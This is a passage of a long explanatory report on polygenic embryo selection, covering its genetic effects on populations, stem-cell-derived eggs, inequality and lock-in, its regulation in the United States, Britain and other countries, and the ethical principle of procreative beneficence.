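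British data show a similar pattern. *The natural selection paper, part 2*, a post about a study its author did with the geneticist Abdel Abdellaoui, reports that several scores correlate with the number of children people have. The correlations are stronger among people with low incomes, little education or no current partner. The study explains them with an economic theory of fertility, in which people who could earn more lose more income by taking time off to raise children. *Human evolution in the USA* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study of three generations in which selection favoured some health-related traits and worked against traits linked to more education.

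These trends depend on social conditions. In the British data, the correlations reverse among older mothers. If later motherhood or cheaper childcare changed who had large families, the scores could stop falling or start to rise without embryo testing.

### The introduction of the National Health Service

Better medical care can also change a generation's average genetic scores, by changing which babies survive. In *Tracing the Genetic Footprints of the UK National Health Service*, Martin-Bassols, Biroli and colleagues (2026) compared people born just before the NHS began in July 1948 with people born just after. The NHS could not change anyone's score, because genes are fixed at conception. If nothing else had changed, any difference in average score between the two groups would come from a change in which babies survived.

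Infant mortality fell by 17%, or 6.5 deaths per 1,000 live births, after the NHS began in 1948. UK Biobank participants born after that had higher average scores for depression and chronic lung disease, and lower scores for education and good self-rated health. The largest differences were 7.5% of a standard deviation, almost exactly what embryo selection in 9% of births would produce. The pattern was strongest among men and in areas where many infants had died before 1948. It also appeared in two other British datasets and in comparisons between siblings. The researchers infer that the NHS saved more of the frailest babies.

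The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is hard to reconcile with the number of lives saved. The extra survivors were about 0.65% of births. By the "share times shift" formula, they could move the average by 7.5% of a standard deviation only if their scores differed from everyone else's by more than 11 standard deviations on average. In a million people, the highest and lowest scores are typically less than 10 standard deviations apart. Even a difference of one standard deviation, which would be large, would move the average by only 0.65% of a standard deviation.

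Preventing stillbirths added some survivors, but far too few to close the gap. Preventing miscarriages could have added more, but the study found no significant change in the birth rate. The largest of many estimates is also likely to be inflated by chance. The NHS result is therefore good evidence that a health policy can affect a population's genetics, but weaker evidence that the effect was as large as reported.

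Few people would regret saving those infants just because an average score changed. Martin-Bassols and colleagues also warn against treating the scores as a measure of genetic fitness, since whether a trait is an advantage depends on the environment.

Changes in the environment have raised IQ scores much faster than embryo selection is likely to. *SRG 4*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, notes that scores rose about 3 points per decade for much of the twentieth century. At that rate, a population gains 3.9 points in 13 years and 0.35 points in 14 months. Researchers still disagree about how much of the rise reflects real ability and about its causes, which may include better nutrition, smaller families and less lead in the air.

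### Why gene frequencies barely move

Thousands of genetic variants contribute to traits such as height and education, so a noticeable change in the average requires only a tiny change in how common each one is. In their review *From Genotype to Phenotype*, Raben, Lello and colleagues (2021) used about 17,000 variants to predict education and 22,000 to predict height. Two of the researchers also worked for Genomic Prediction.

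Suppose a score consists of *n* variants with equal effects, each at a frequency of 50%. If selection raises the average score by *s* standard deviations, the frequency of each favoured variant rises by

*s* / (2√(2*n*))

If all parents selected the best of five embryos, *s* would be 0.82. The frequency of each variant would rise from 50% to 50.2% for a trait with 17,000 variants, and from 50% to 52.9% for a trait with only 100. Real variants differ in frequency and effect, so some would move further than others, but hardly any common variant would come close to disappearing.

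Selection on a polygenic trait can shift the population's average at once, even though the frequency of each gene variant barely changes, because the small changes all affect the trait in the same direction. This kind of selection can act on differences between almost any two siblings, whereas sterilising people with a recessive condition would have worked slowly because it missed the healthy carriers.

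### Selection over several generations

The gains can add up, because selected children pass their variants on. If everyone selected the best of five embryos, the average would rise by 3.9 points per generation, or 15.6 points over four generations (about a century). Allowing for failed transfers, the total would be nearer 7 points. With 9% use instead of universal use, the total would be at most 1.4 points. Companies would need to keep retraining their scores, because the links between marker variants and the causal variants near them weaken over generations.

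Cattle breeding gives an idea of how far repeated selection can go. *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* (Ogbunugafor and Edge, 2022) reports that genomic prediction roughly doubled the rate at which breeding improves milk yield in dairy cows. But breeders also decide which animals reproduce, and a single bull can father thousands of calves. Embryo selection has much less variation to work with, because it leaves every couple free to have children and chooses only among their own embryos. Breeders also control the environment and want to improve the herd, whereas parents want an accurate prediction about one child.

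If parents stopped selecting, the average would stay at its new level. To undo the change, later generations would have to select in the other direction for about as many generations as the original change took. That is much easier than restoring a variant that has been lost, and after one generation of moderate use there would be very little to undo.

### Eggs made from body cells

Today, the number of eggs a doctor can collect limits how much selection can achieve and how many people will put up with IVF. In vitro gametogenesis (IVG) could remove both limits. A laboratory would turn blood or skin cells into stem cells, and then into eggs or sperm. A patient could have hundreds of embryos without hormone injections or surgery.

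With a score that explains 10% of the variance in IQ, selecting the best of five embryos gains 3.9 points, the best of 100 gains 8.4, and the best of 500 gains 10.2. Failed transfers would also reduce the gain less with 100 embryos, because the second- and third-best are nearly as good as the first. At a birth rate of 38% per transfer, about 7 of the 8.4 points would remain with 100 embryos, but only 1.7 of the 3.9 with five.

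Branwen argues that selecting from large numbers of embryos could raise a trait by one to two standard deviations, and that the children of today's IVF users would then dominate the next generation's elite positions. A gain of two standard deviations isn't achievable for IQ, because gaining 30 points from 500 embryos would require a score that explains 87% of the variance. With a score that explains 10%, selected children in the United States would make up about 11% of people with an IQ above 130. They would be only 2.8% of births, so they would be heavily overrepresented in that group but would not dominate it.

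Shulman and Bostrom describe a more extreme possibility called iterated embryo selection. Scientists would choose the best embryos, turn their cells into new eggs and sperm within about six months, combine these to make more embryos, and repeat. In an abstract reproduced in *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow calls this "in vitro eugenics" because several human generations would pass in a laboratory without anyone being born.

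In theory, ten rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos would add 52 IQ points in five years. But the final embryos would be about 11 standard deviations above average on the score used to select them, while the highest-scoring of the world's 8 billion people is probably about 6 above. Nobody knows what such a genome would do. The children would also be less closely related to the parents who raised them, and the procedure would need many donors, or extra selection against harmful recessive variants, to avoid harm from inbreeding.

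### What laboratories could do by late 2026

No laboratory has announced a human birth from an egg or sperm grown from stem cells. In 2016, the biologist Katsuhiko Hayashi turned mouse skin cells into working eggs, and the resulting pups grew up healthy and had young of their own.

The Californian company Conception, which works with Hayashi, reported in *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (June 2026) that its researchers had turned blood cells into stem cells and grown these into miniature ovaries. Some cells inside became primary oocytes, an early stage of egg, and began meiosis, the cell division that leaves an egg with one set of chromosomes instead of two. The company has not yet grown them into mature eggs that could be fertilised.

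A different method has already produced eggs that can be fertilised. *Creados óvulos humanos fecundables a partir de células de la piel* (Vazquez, 2026) describes preliminary work using the cloning technique that produced Dolly the sheep, in which scientists replace the nucleus of a donor's egg with one from a skin cell. The method might help women who have no usable eggs, as well as male couples. But each attempt uses up a donor's egg, so it would not supply the hundreds of eggs that large-scale selection needs.

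Sperm research is at a similar stage. Penn Today's *New Penn Vet research moves science closer to a solution* (2026) reports that University of Pennsylvania researchers turned human skin or blood cells into early-stage sperm cells by transplanting the cells into live mice. EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice* adds that some began meiosis but none matured fully. Some groups claim to have gone further and grown human sperm in the laboratory. Delange's *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis* (2026) covers researchers who examined those claims and the scientific and safety problems that remain.

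The Effective Altruism Forum entry cites a median forecast of 2033 for the first birth from eggs or sperm made from stem cells. Even if that forecast is right, one healthy baby would not show that the method was safe enough for fertile couples to prefer it to ordinary conception.

### Income and ancestry

Embryo selection can create a large gap between groups while barely changing the national average. If the richest tenth of families all chose the best of five embryos and nobody else did, the national average would rise by only 0.39 points, but their children would gain 3.9 points relative to everyone else. Noema's *Optimized Offspring* describes the result as "a market sorting who can buy a potential genetic advantage".

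IVG could widen that gap. At Orchid's 2025 price of about $2,500 per embryo, testing five embryos costs $12,500 for a gain of 3.9 points, while testing 100 costs $250,000 for a gain of 8.4 points. Few families could afford to test 100, but a company might charge much less for bulk testing, or a health service could pay for everyone.

Families who pay the same price for embryo selection could get very different benefits depending on their ancestry. Ogbunugafor and Edge report that the largest height study, with 5.4 million participants, produced a score that explains 40% of the variance among people of European ancestry but only 10% to 20% among people of other ancestries. By the gain formula, the best of five embryos would be about 3.4 centimetres taller than average for families of European ancestry and 1.7 to 2.4 centimetres taller for others. Capalbo and colleagues list both unequal access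 and lower accuracy outside European populations among the main possible harms to society.

The belief that selected children are superior could matter more than any difference in their genes. Martschenko and Trejo warn that children born without selection might face lower expectations and discrimination. Ogbunugafor and Edge make a similar point about the 1997 film *Gattaca*, in which employers reject people because of genetic predictions that often turn out to be wrong. With a gap of 3.9 points, a randomly chosen unselected child would still have about a 43% chance of outscoring a selected one, so a school or employer that judged ability by whether a child had been selected would often be wrong.

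### How partner choice could preserve a gap

Whether an advantage lasts depends on whom the selected children marry. A child gets half its genes from each parent, so if a selected person has children with someone from the general population, those children inherit half the advantage on average, or all of it if both partners have the same advantage. The table shows the advantage in a family that gains 3.9 points each time it selects an embryo.

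| Generation | Partners from the general population, family selects once | Same partners, family selects every time | Partners with an equal advantage, family selects once | Same partners, family selects every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 5.9 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 6.8 | 3.9 | 11.7 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 7.3 | 3.9 | 15.6 |

If a family selects embryos in every generation but marries people from the general population, its advantage can never exceed 7.8 points, because each marriage halves the advantage built up so far. The advantage keeps growing if the partners are equally advantaged. Real families would fall between these extremes, since people tend to marry others with similar education and income but do not see each other's embryo reports.

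People already influence their children's genes by choosing a partner. A researcher quoted by Noema says that people are "much better than a polygenic score" at judging the traits parents care about, because they can watch how a prospective partner behaves. A couple's choice of each other therefore probably influences their children more than a choice among five embryos. Embryo selection would add to existing inequality, but only modestly unless rich families used it repeatedly, married each other and had access to many more eggs.

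### How an objective could become fixed

Value lock-in means that a choice of objective becomes hard to revise after it has spread. Genes are a weak source of lock-in because a later generation could reverse a small genetic shift. The companies, data and expectations that grow up around an objective could be harder to change.

If most clinics bought their rankings from the same company, its weights would apply to families in many countries, and a clinic that wanted different weights would have to build its own scores or persuade the company to change. Iterated embryo selection would make such concentration more likely. Shulman and Bostrom point out that its fixed costs could be spread across many children, so a few laboratories might supply closely related embryos to thousands of families.

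The available data also make some traits easier to select for than others. Raben and colleagues argue that the main limit on genetic prediction is the amount of data, not algorithms or computing power. Researchers have large datasets on height, schooling and common diseases, but very little data on kindness or a sense of humour. Parents can select only for traits with a score, and demand for the existing scores gives companies a reason to improve those first. An industry standard could reinforce this if it certified scores for a fixed list of traits and clinics stopped offering other scores.

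Parents would find it hardest to stop selecting for a trait when their children compete on it. Suppose everyone selects for IQ and the average rises by 3.9 points. A couple who then declined to select would have a child at the 40th percentile on average, instead of the 50th. All the parents might prefer that nobody selected, since their children would hold the same ranks without the cost, but no couple could bring that about by stopping alone. Parents have less reason to fear their children falling behind in health, because a child with a lower risk of diabetes benefits just as much when every other child has a lower risk too.

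An objective can also become outdated. If a cheap treatment made heart disease rare, selecting embryos with an index that still gave it a large weight would do less to reduce other diseases, for little benefit.

Embryo selection shows little sign of lock-in so far. The known customers number in the hundreds, four companies compete for them, and the companies replace their scores every few years. A vendor can change the weights in its scores in an afternoon, much faster than the decades it could take to repeal a sterilisation law.

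### Whether parents' preferences cancel out

Supporters of parental choice reply that parents want different things, so no single objective will dominate. Flanigan predicts that many couples will reject embryo selection, and suggests that some might select for Down syndrome if they thought their children would be happier. This argument is strongest for traits where parents want opposite things, such as a child's sex in the United States.

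For most traits the companies screen for, parents disagree about how much the trait matters but not about which direction is better. Larkin and her husband disagreed about how much weight to give intelligence, but both wanted a higher IQ. Very few parents would pay to raise their child's risk of schizophrenia. Different priorities therefore weaken the effect on these traits without cancelling it, as do couples who decline selection.

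Dilution can be large. If every couple selected on just one of ten unrelated traits, including IQ, and their choices were spread evenly, universal use would raise the average IQ by 0.39 points instead of 3.9. If each couple gave all ten traits equal weight, average IQ would rise by 1.2 points (3.9 / √10), because the embryo that is best overall is usually better than average on most traits. The other nine traits would also improve, so the population would still change, but by less on each trait.

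A default ranking would undo much of this dilution. If 60% of couples accepted a ranking based on IQ and the others spread their choices evenly over the ten traits, average IQ would rise by 2.5 points, more than six times as much as with independent choices. The argument that parents' varied choices would dilute the effect is therefore convincing only if parents choose for themselves.

Side effects and errors in a shared score add up across a population, even if each couple has its own reasons for using it. One estimate is that selecting embryos for education raises the risk of bipolar disorder from 1.0% to 1.16%. At that rate, in a country with 600,000 births a year, universal selection on that score would cause about 960 extra cases per year of births, and selection in 9% of births would cause about 86. A single clinic would see too few of these children to notice the increase, and most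 of them would not become ill until at least their late teens. By then, parents would have been using the same score to choose embryos for nearly two decades.

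## The law in the United States, Britain and elsewhere

An American company can sell couples a ranking of their embryos by predicted IQ without first showing a regulator that the ranking works. In Britain, a clinician who used the same ranking to choose an embryo would be acting unlawfully. Some British couples have got round this by obtaining their embryos' genetic data and sending it to the United States.

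### What American regulators can check

An embryo score can fail because the laboratory misread the DNA, because the score does not predict the trait, or because the company exaggerated what it can do. American regulators inspect laboratories and can act against misleading advertising after it appears, but none has to check whether a score predicts the trait before a company sells it. Rahim's *Designer Babies?* describes American embryo selection as governed only by individual clinicians and market forces.

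Nucleus, for example, did not have to satisfy a reviewer before selling its newest IQ score. In September 2026, the company presented a model that explained about 19% of the variation in cognitive ability within families, according to Radar Digital. It had tested the model on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in UK Biobank. The sibling study in the previous section put the ceiling for such scores at 14%. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but a reviewer would want to know why they differ.

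The FDA is the obvious candidate for that job because it regulates medical devices, including test kits. For decades it also claimed authority over laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs and runs, but it mostly chose not to use it. In May 2024, it issued a rule that would have phased in device requirements for these tests over four years. Laboratory trade groups sued, and on 31 March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the rule. The judge held that a laboratory-developed test is a professional service and not a device, so Congress had never given the FDA power over it. The agency formally withdrew the rule that September.

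The ruling removed the most likely way of having embryo scores checked before sale, though it may not protect every company. Nucleus analyses data that other laboratories produce, so the FDA could argue that Nucleus sells software rather than a laboratory service. That argument would be easier to make for a diabetes score than for an IQ score, because federal law defines a device largely by its medical purpose.

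To certify a laboratory under a 1988 federal law known as CLIA, inspectors check its staff, its quality control and the accuracy of its measurements. A certificate is good evidence that the laboratory can correctly read the DNA letter at a given position, but it does not show whether people with that letter get diabetes more often. It has been unclear how far CLIA applies to embryos, or to companies that only analyse data, although commercial testing laboratories generally hold certificates.

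The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising and expects companies to have reliable scientific evidence for health claims. But the September decision against Nucleus came from the NAD, part of the advertising industry's system of self-regulation. It recommended that Nucleus change or drop several claims because the company's evidence did not show that it could identify the embryo with the highest adult IQ. The NAD cannot fine a company, but it can refer the case to the FTC if Nucleus loses its appeal and ignores the decision. The decision covers only the advertising, and in December CBS News still listed intelligence among the traits that Nucleus offers to predict.

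States license doctors and have their own consumer-protection laws. New York regulates laboratories more strictly than most states. It requires them to have a permit to test samples from its residents, and it reviews tests that the FDA has not cleared, including the evidence that a result is medically meaningful. It is unclear how much of this applies to a company that only interprets DNA data. As of December 2026, no state appears to have passed a law specifically on polygenic embryo scores. Martschenko and Trejo argue in *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* that the leading companies are based in the United States because it has no rules.

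### Why lawsuits are a weak check

Parents who think a company misled them can sue. *The Intersection of Genetics and Law* (2025), a law firm's article in the National Law Review, lists negligence, breach of contract and misrepresentation as possible claims. In its hypothetical example, parents choose an embryo for its predicted IQ and later learn that the child has bipolar disorder. The firm advises companies to provide thorough counselling and careful consent forms, which would also make such a case harder to win.

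Proving a score wrong would be difficult. Suppose a company predicts a 22% risk of type 2 diabetes and the child develops it at 45. At that risk, about one child in five would become ill, so a single case does not contradict the prediction. The parents would need results from hundreds of other children, and the deadline for suing would probably have passed decades earlier.

A similar problem arose in a case about embryo testing in general, where a federal judge in Colorado dismissed a proposed class action accusing a chain of fertility clinics of marketing genetic tests deceptively. According to Law360's *Fertility Chain Beats Suit Alleging Bogus Embryo Test Claims*, none of the patients had claimed that their own tests were inaccurate or had caused a miscarriage or failed pregnancy. Another law firm's notice, *Nucleus and Orchid Embryo Testing Investigation*, says the two companies' claims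 may mislead parents, but such an investigation is not a lawsuit.

Liability can also encourage testing. *The new frontier in assisted reproduction* (Raz, Halsband and colleagues, 2025) points out that American doctors may fear being sued for not offering the best available screening. If so, a doctor who doubts the scores may still think it safer to mention them.

### The British rule

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 prohibits embryo testing except for a short list of purposes. Clinics may look for abnormalities that affect an embryo's chance of becoming a baby, which is why PGT-A is lawful. They may look for a genetic or chromosomal abnormality if there is a particular risk that the embryo has it and a significant risk that a person with it will become seriously ill. They may also test for sex to avoid a serious sex-linked condition, or for a tissue match with a sick brother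 or sister.

The HFEA's board confirmed in September 2025 that polygenic screening fits none of these purposes, according to its chief executive, Thompson, in *PGT-P is not lawful in the UK, is not supported by evidence*. HFEA chair Julia Chain told a London conference that the law allows a search for the presence of a condition, while polygenic screening assesses how likely the condition is, according to BioNews' *UK couples sending embryo data to USA for PGT-P*.

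Clinics may lawfully test embryos for *BRCA1* variants, even though these, like high polygenic scores, only raise the risk of disease. The legal difference is that a harmful *BRCA1* variant is an identifiable abnormality that an embryo either has or lacks, whereas every embryo has a polygenic score. One odd result is that two parents with type 2 diabetes cannot legally use a score to reduce their child's high risk of the disease, because no single gene is responsible.

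Thompson also argues that polygenic screening may reduce patients' chances of having a baby, because they may discard healthy embryos over a risk that never materialises. This is a good objection to excluding embryos, but a weaker one to using a score only to decide the order of transfer, since the patient keeps every embryo. She would still lose time if the embryo ranked first had a poor chance of implanting.

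### How British patients use the raw-data route

The route begins with a lawful test and ends with a request that a clinic may not recognise as unlawful:

1. A couple has IVF in Britain and pays for PGT-A. The laboratory biopsies each embryo, and the newest versions of the test often sequence its genome.
2. The couple asks the laboratory for the raw data, citing data protection law.
3. They send the files to an American company, which calculates polygenic scores and returns a ranking.
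4. They tell the British clinic which embryo they want to transfer. Clinics' consent forms for thawing routinely ask for a preference, and patients do not have to give a reason.

In 2025, two patients at Avenues, a London fertility clinic, told staff that they had sent their embryos' data to an American company. The clinic's founder, the embryologist Cristina Hickman, describes the case in BioNews' *Why I think PGT-P should be legalised in the UK*. The clinic had taken no part and could not interpret the scores or arrange counselling, but it remained responsible for the patients' care. Lead Pakistan's *UK IVF couples use legal loophole to rank embryos*, a reprint of a Guardian report, says Herasight charged $50,000 (£37,000) at the time to assess any number of embryos.

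The HFEA accepts that couples may seek testing or treatment abroad. But Thompson warns that a British clinician who acts on a preference based on polygenic results would face regulatory action. He cites a licence condition that forbids transferring an embryo if it, or material taken from it, has had an unauthorised genetic test. Taken literally, the condition might bar clinicians from transferring any embryo the company scored, including the ones the couple would have chosen anyway. A court would have to decide whether a new analysis of existing data counts as a new test.

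Enforcement depends on what patients tell the clinic. If a couple ask for a particular embryo without mentioning the ranking, the clinic cannot tell that they used it. The rule therefore gives patients a reason to hide information from their doctor. Refusing is awkward even when the clinic knows about the ranking. Hickman doubts that a judge would make a patient accept a different embryo from the one she asked for, though no court has ruled on this.

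### Whether the data belong to the patient

Hickman says her patients had a legal right to get the files from the laboratory. Thompson disagrees. In his view, data that clinics cannot lawfully use for treatment decisions are not the patient's personal data, so data protection law gives patients no right to them.

*PGT-P in the UK the public needs more from the HFEA*, a reply to Thompson in BioNews, argues that a restriction on clinical use does not obviously cancel people's right to access their own data under Article 15 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation. It concedes that whether this right covers an embryo's genome is an open question, because the genome may count as data about a separate biological entity. Neither the courts nor the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, has given definitive guidance.

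The patients have a fairly strong genetic argument here. For any stretch of the mother's genome, there is a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) that at least one of five embryos has inherited a particular one of her two copies. Complete sequences from five embryos would therefore reveal nearly all of both parents' genomes, including their own risks of disease. It is therefore hard to treat the files as unrelated to the parents, whatever a clinic may do with them. If Thompson's reading prevailed, though, laboratories could refuse such requests and block the route at its second step.

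### Proposals to change British law

Hickman wants Parliament to legalise polygenic screening for health risks under the HFEA's supervision, with compulsory counselling and clear limits on what clinics may use. She opposes selection for intelligence or appearance. She argues mainly that the ban has pushed patients towards unregulated companies without stopping the practice, and that only those who can afford it benefit. As a clinic founder, she would have a commercial interest in the change, but the two patients she describes are a real example of the problem.

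Britain's Parliament has changed fertility law before. It ended anonymity for new sperm and egg donors in 2005. In 2015 it allowed mitochondrial donation, which uses part of a donor's egg to prevent some inherited diseases. It later extended the storage limit for eggs and embryos from ten years to as many as 55.

The reply to Thompson adds that British law doesn't require proof that a treatment works before clinics offer it. British women had 2,567 egg-freezing cycles in 2019 and 6,932 in 2023, although American specialists called the technique experimental until 2012. The HFEA's advisers gave PGT-A their worst rating in 2019 but by 2023 rated it favourably for reducing miscarriage. These examples show that early caution can prove excessive. They do not make polygenic screening lawful, because egg freezing involves no embryo test and PGT-A serves a purpose that the Act lists.

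The HFEA agrees that parts of the Act are outdated and has proposed reforms, but Thompson leaves the decision on polygenic screening to Parliament. He notes that a joint committee of both Houses examined the current testing rules before they became law, and says a wider law would need similar scrutiny.

### Germany, France, Israel and China

In *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, Ishii (2026) reviewed ten countries and found that only the United States clearly allows polygenic embryo screening. Ishii classes Britain as explicitly prohibiting it and says that Germany, France, China and four others "probably" do not permit it. Russia may allow it for some diseases. The review leaves out Israel, which Raz and colleagues cover.

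| Country | Permitted reasons for testing embryos | Who oversees it | Polygenic screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | no legal limit | professional societies, whose opinions are not binding | allowed |
| Britain | purposes listed in the Act | HFEA | unlawful |
| Germany | serious genetic illness, or abnormality that leads to stillbirth or miscarriage | an ethics commission | probably not permitted |
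| France | severe and incurable disease, or a tissue match for a sick sibling | specialist centres and a national agency | probably not permitted |
| China | single-gene, chromosomal or sex-linked disease, or congenital anomaly | the clinic | probably not permitted |
| Israel | state guidelines for funded disease testing | no specific framework for polygenic screening | no explicit rule |

Germany and France probably prohibit the use of polygenic scores to select embryos. Martschenko and Trejo say that both countries have banned it outright, and Raz and colleagues also describe it as prohibited in Germany. Ishii, however, infers the bans from laws that list permitted uses and do not mention polygenic scores. A company could try to argue that a very high risk of schizophrenia is a "serious genetic illness", though a German ethics commission would be unlikely to agree.

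China's rules affect the most patients. The country had 1.12 million IVF cycles in 2019, about 45% of the total for the ten countries in Ishii's review, compared with 7% for the United States. The rules are health ministry guidelines from 2001 and 2003, and Ishii lists only the clinics themselves as overseers. If China permitted polygenic screening, many more births could involve selection there than in the United States.

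Germany's strictness stems largely from the history of Nazi eugenics. German public opinion is more permissive than the law, and Raz and colleagues cite a study that found wide secular support for testing embryos for any genetic disease. Israel has one of the world's highest rates of IVF per person and tends to adopt new reproductive technology quickly. A popular embryo ranking could therefore reach a larger share of births there than in most countries, unless the government sets limits first.

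These laws can change. Germany and Italy once banned all genetic testing of embryos, then allowed it for serious disease after public debate or court rulings. Ishii expects most countries to follow Britain's ban for now, but thinks some may later permit cautious use for serious diseases that begin in adulthood.

### What cross-border treatment does to a ban

A national ban can stop local clinics from offering a test, but patients can still travel abroad for it. Nucleus Genomics announced in *Fertility Institute of Hawaii Joins Nucleus IVF+ Network* (2026) that a partnership with Hawaii's largest IVF practice would widen access for patients from Japan, Korea, China, Australia and New Zealand. Ishii thinks that at least three of those five countries probably prohibit such testing. The raw-data route is easier still, since only the files have to be sent abroad.

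Bans still influence what companies sell locally. Nucleus Genomics says its service in India will leave out trait selection and not disclose an embryo's sex, in line with national rules. Indian couples who want a son or an IQ ranking must therefore go elsewhere, which costs more and deters some of them.

A ban that some patients evade can still prevent most of the effect on a population. Suppose one British IVF birth in 100 followed a ranking by predicted IQ obtained abroad, with the full gain of 3.9 points. IVF accounts for 3.2% of births, so the national average would rise by about 0.001 points (0.00032 × 3.9). If all British IVF patients used the ranking, it would rise by 0.12 points. The ban does much less to ensure that patients are treated equally, because avoiding it takes £37,000, which most couples cannot spare.

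Evasion of a national ban matters more when it is easy and many people share a strong preference. The Chinese ring that smuggled blood samples abroad for sex tests could serve any pregnant woman. Polygenic screening requires IVF, which keeps the number of evaders low. Eggs made from body cells could remove much of that barrier, and national bans would then be harder to maintain.

### When grading software is a medical device

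The United States regulates embryo-grading software more strictly than polygenic scores. The FDA has classed systems that assess embryo images as moderate-risk devices since 2014, and it requires clinical evidence that they predict how embryos develop. Alife's Embryo Predict went through FDA review, while Nucleus's IQ score did not have to. American law therefore requires evidence for predictions of pregnancy, which clinics could check themselves within weeks, but not for predictions of adult disease, which they could not check this way.

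In the European Union, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, and the definition expressly includes products that support conception. Software that informs treatment decisions usually requires an independent assessment before sale. A polygenic score for disease would probably count as a diagnostic device, since European law covers tests for predisposition to disease. A score for IQ may have no medical purpose and could fall outside device law. Most of the countries Ishii reviewed would still forbid using it on an embryo.

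The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs independent assessment, so most commercial embryo-grading networks should qualify. Their makers will have to manage risks, document their training data, keep records, provide for human oversight and monitor how the product performs after sale. These duties do not yet apply. They were originally due to start for medical devices on 2 August 2027, and the EU has since moved to delay them until August 2028.

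Under the Act, an AI system that a public authority uses to decide who is eligible for health care is also high-risk. A points table written by officials does not count as AI, so a funding formula of this kind can exclude thousands of couples without falling under the Act.

### Whether anyone must check the sex ratio

No American or European rule specifically requires a manufacturer to check whether its grading software changes the sex ratio at birth. The closest is the EU AI Act's duty to look for biases in training data that could harm people's health or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. A manufacturer could argue that an embryo is not a person in discrimination law and that all patients get the same service. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits eugenic practices, especially those that aim at selecting people, but an accidental preference for faster-developing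 embryos has no such aim.

Bans on sex selection do not solve the problem either. Most of the countries in Ishii's review restrict testing embryos for sex without a medical reason, but a clinic that transfers more male embryos because they score higher is not testing for sex and may not know the sex of any of them.

A rule requiring manufacturers to test their software for a sex preference would cost them little to follow. In the earlier example, the software ranked the male embryo first in 54% of mixed-sex pairs. To have an 80% chance of detecting that preference, a manufacturer would need about 1,200 independent pairs of embryos whose sex it already knew from PGT-A. Regulators could require this test before approval and again after each major update. They could also ask national registries to record which software ranked each transferred embryo. A 1992 federal law already requires American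 clinics to report their success rates, but it covers pregnancies and births, not the algorithm used to choose the embryo.

### A ban, licensing or disclosure

The best argument for banning polygenic screening is that society would discover its mistakes too late, as it might with a link between education scores and bipolar disorder. Legislators can lift a ban at any time, as Germany's did with embryo testing, but nobody can reverse the choice of an embryo once a child is born. Ishii also fears that parents who trust a score too much will neglect the upbringing that even healthy or able children need, or pressure a child to live up to the prediction. The evidence for these fears is thin, although false expectations were the most common concern in an American survey he cites.

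A complete ban on selection would immediately deny a possible benefit to families with a serious disease, to avoid harms that come mostly from other uses. Martschenko and Trejo, who want much tighter regulation, admit that it is difficult to justify denying selection to parents with schizophrenia or Crohn's disease. In the earlier example of a couple with one affected partner, selection reduced the child's risk from 10.0% to 5.8%.

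Licensing could separate these cases. A regulator could approve only scores that predict differences between siblings, and only for couples whose expected reduction in risk exceeded a threshold. A threshold of 4 percentage points would include the couple in that example but exclude a couple at average risk who wanted to avoid type 1 diabetes, because selection would lower their child's risk by only 0.12 points. A licence could also require clinics to report every selection to a registry, so that researchers could follow the children.

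Somebody would have to set that accuracy threshold, and Martschenko and Trejo note that no agreed standard exists. A regulator would also have to define what it was protecting. Rahim contrasts a disease-based rule, under which it is hard to separate illness from normal variation, with a "welfarist" rule that would allow selection for any trait that reliably improves wellbeing. The welfarist rule could permit choosing a child's sex or skin colour in a prejudiced society, because prejudice makes some people's lives worse. The disease-based rule is cruder but harder to abuse. Approval could also give the scores more authority than they deserve, and patients refused a licence could still go abroad.

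Disclosure rules would leave the choice to parents and require companies to describe the product accurately. Nucleus's headline figure of 14.3 IQ points would fall to about 7.2, the gain over an average embryo, or to about 4.3 after allowing for failed transfers. A rule could require every advertisement to give the last figure and the absolute risks for diseases. Supporters can reasonably argue that adults who receive accurate figures need no further protection, and the United States could introduce such a rule without deciding which traits are acceptable.

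Disclosure would do little about population-level effects, however. A couple could understand their own figures and still not know how many others had chosen the same trait. Accurate labels might also increase demand for the scores that work. Of the three approaches, disclosure is the easiest to adopt in the United States, while licensing suits Britain better because it already has a regulator that inspects clinics and keeps a register of treatments. A British licence limited to serious disease in high-risk families would treat those families more like carriers of a *BRCA1* variant, but it would not stop a couple who wanted an IQ ranking from requesting their data.

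## Who should decide what embryo selection aims at

Where the law allows clinics to rank embryos, someone has to decide what makes one embryo better than another. In the United States, parents and companies share that decision. According to the best-known philosophical argument on the subject, parents should make the choice, but the right choice is the child who can expect the best life.

### The principle of procreative beneficence

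The philosopher Julian Savulescu named this principle in 2001. Sparrow (2007), in *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics*, quotes it before attacking it. It tells a couple to pick, out of all their possible children, the one whose life is likely to go best on the evidence they have. If several have equally good prospects, any of them will do. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A couple with several embryos has to transfer one first, and genetic tests give some idea of how each life might go.
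2. Parents who avoid an embryo with a serious disease do so because the disease would make the child's life worse.
3. Other traits, such as intelligence, can also make a life better or worse, so the same concern gives parents a reason to select for them.
4. Selection harms none of the possible children, because the child who is born would not have existed if the parents had chosen differently.

Parents should therefore choose the embryo with the best expected life, even when all of the embryos are healthy.

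The third step extends the argument from medicine to IQ. A parent could accept it and still doubt that four more IQ points would improve a child's life. The fourth step answers one objection but raises another. If parents choose the embryo with worse prospects, their child has no grounds for complaint, so it is unclear whom they have wronged.

Sparrow thinks Savulescu never settles whether parents have an obligation to choose the best child or only a reason to. If they only have a reason, they can weigh it against others, such as wanting to leave the matter to chance. An obligation would be far stricter than anything people expect of parents now. Nobody blames a couple for spending some of their income on themselves, or for not teaching their child English, Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish.

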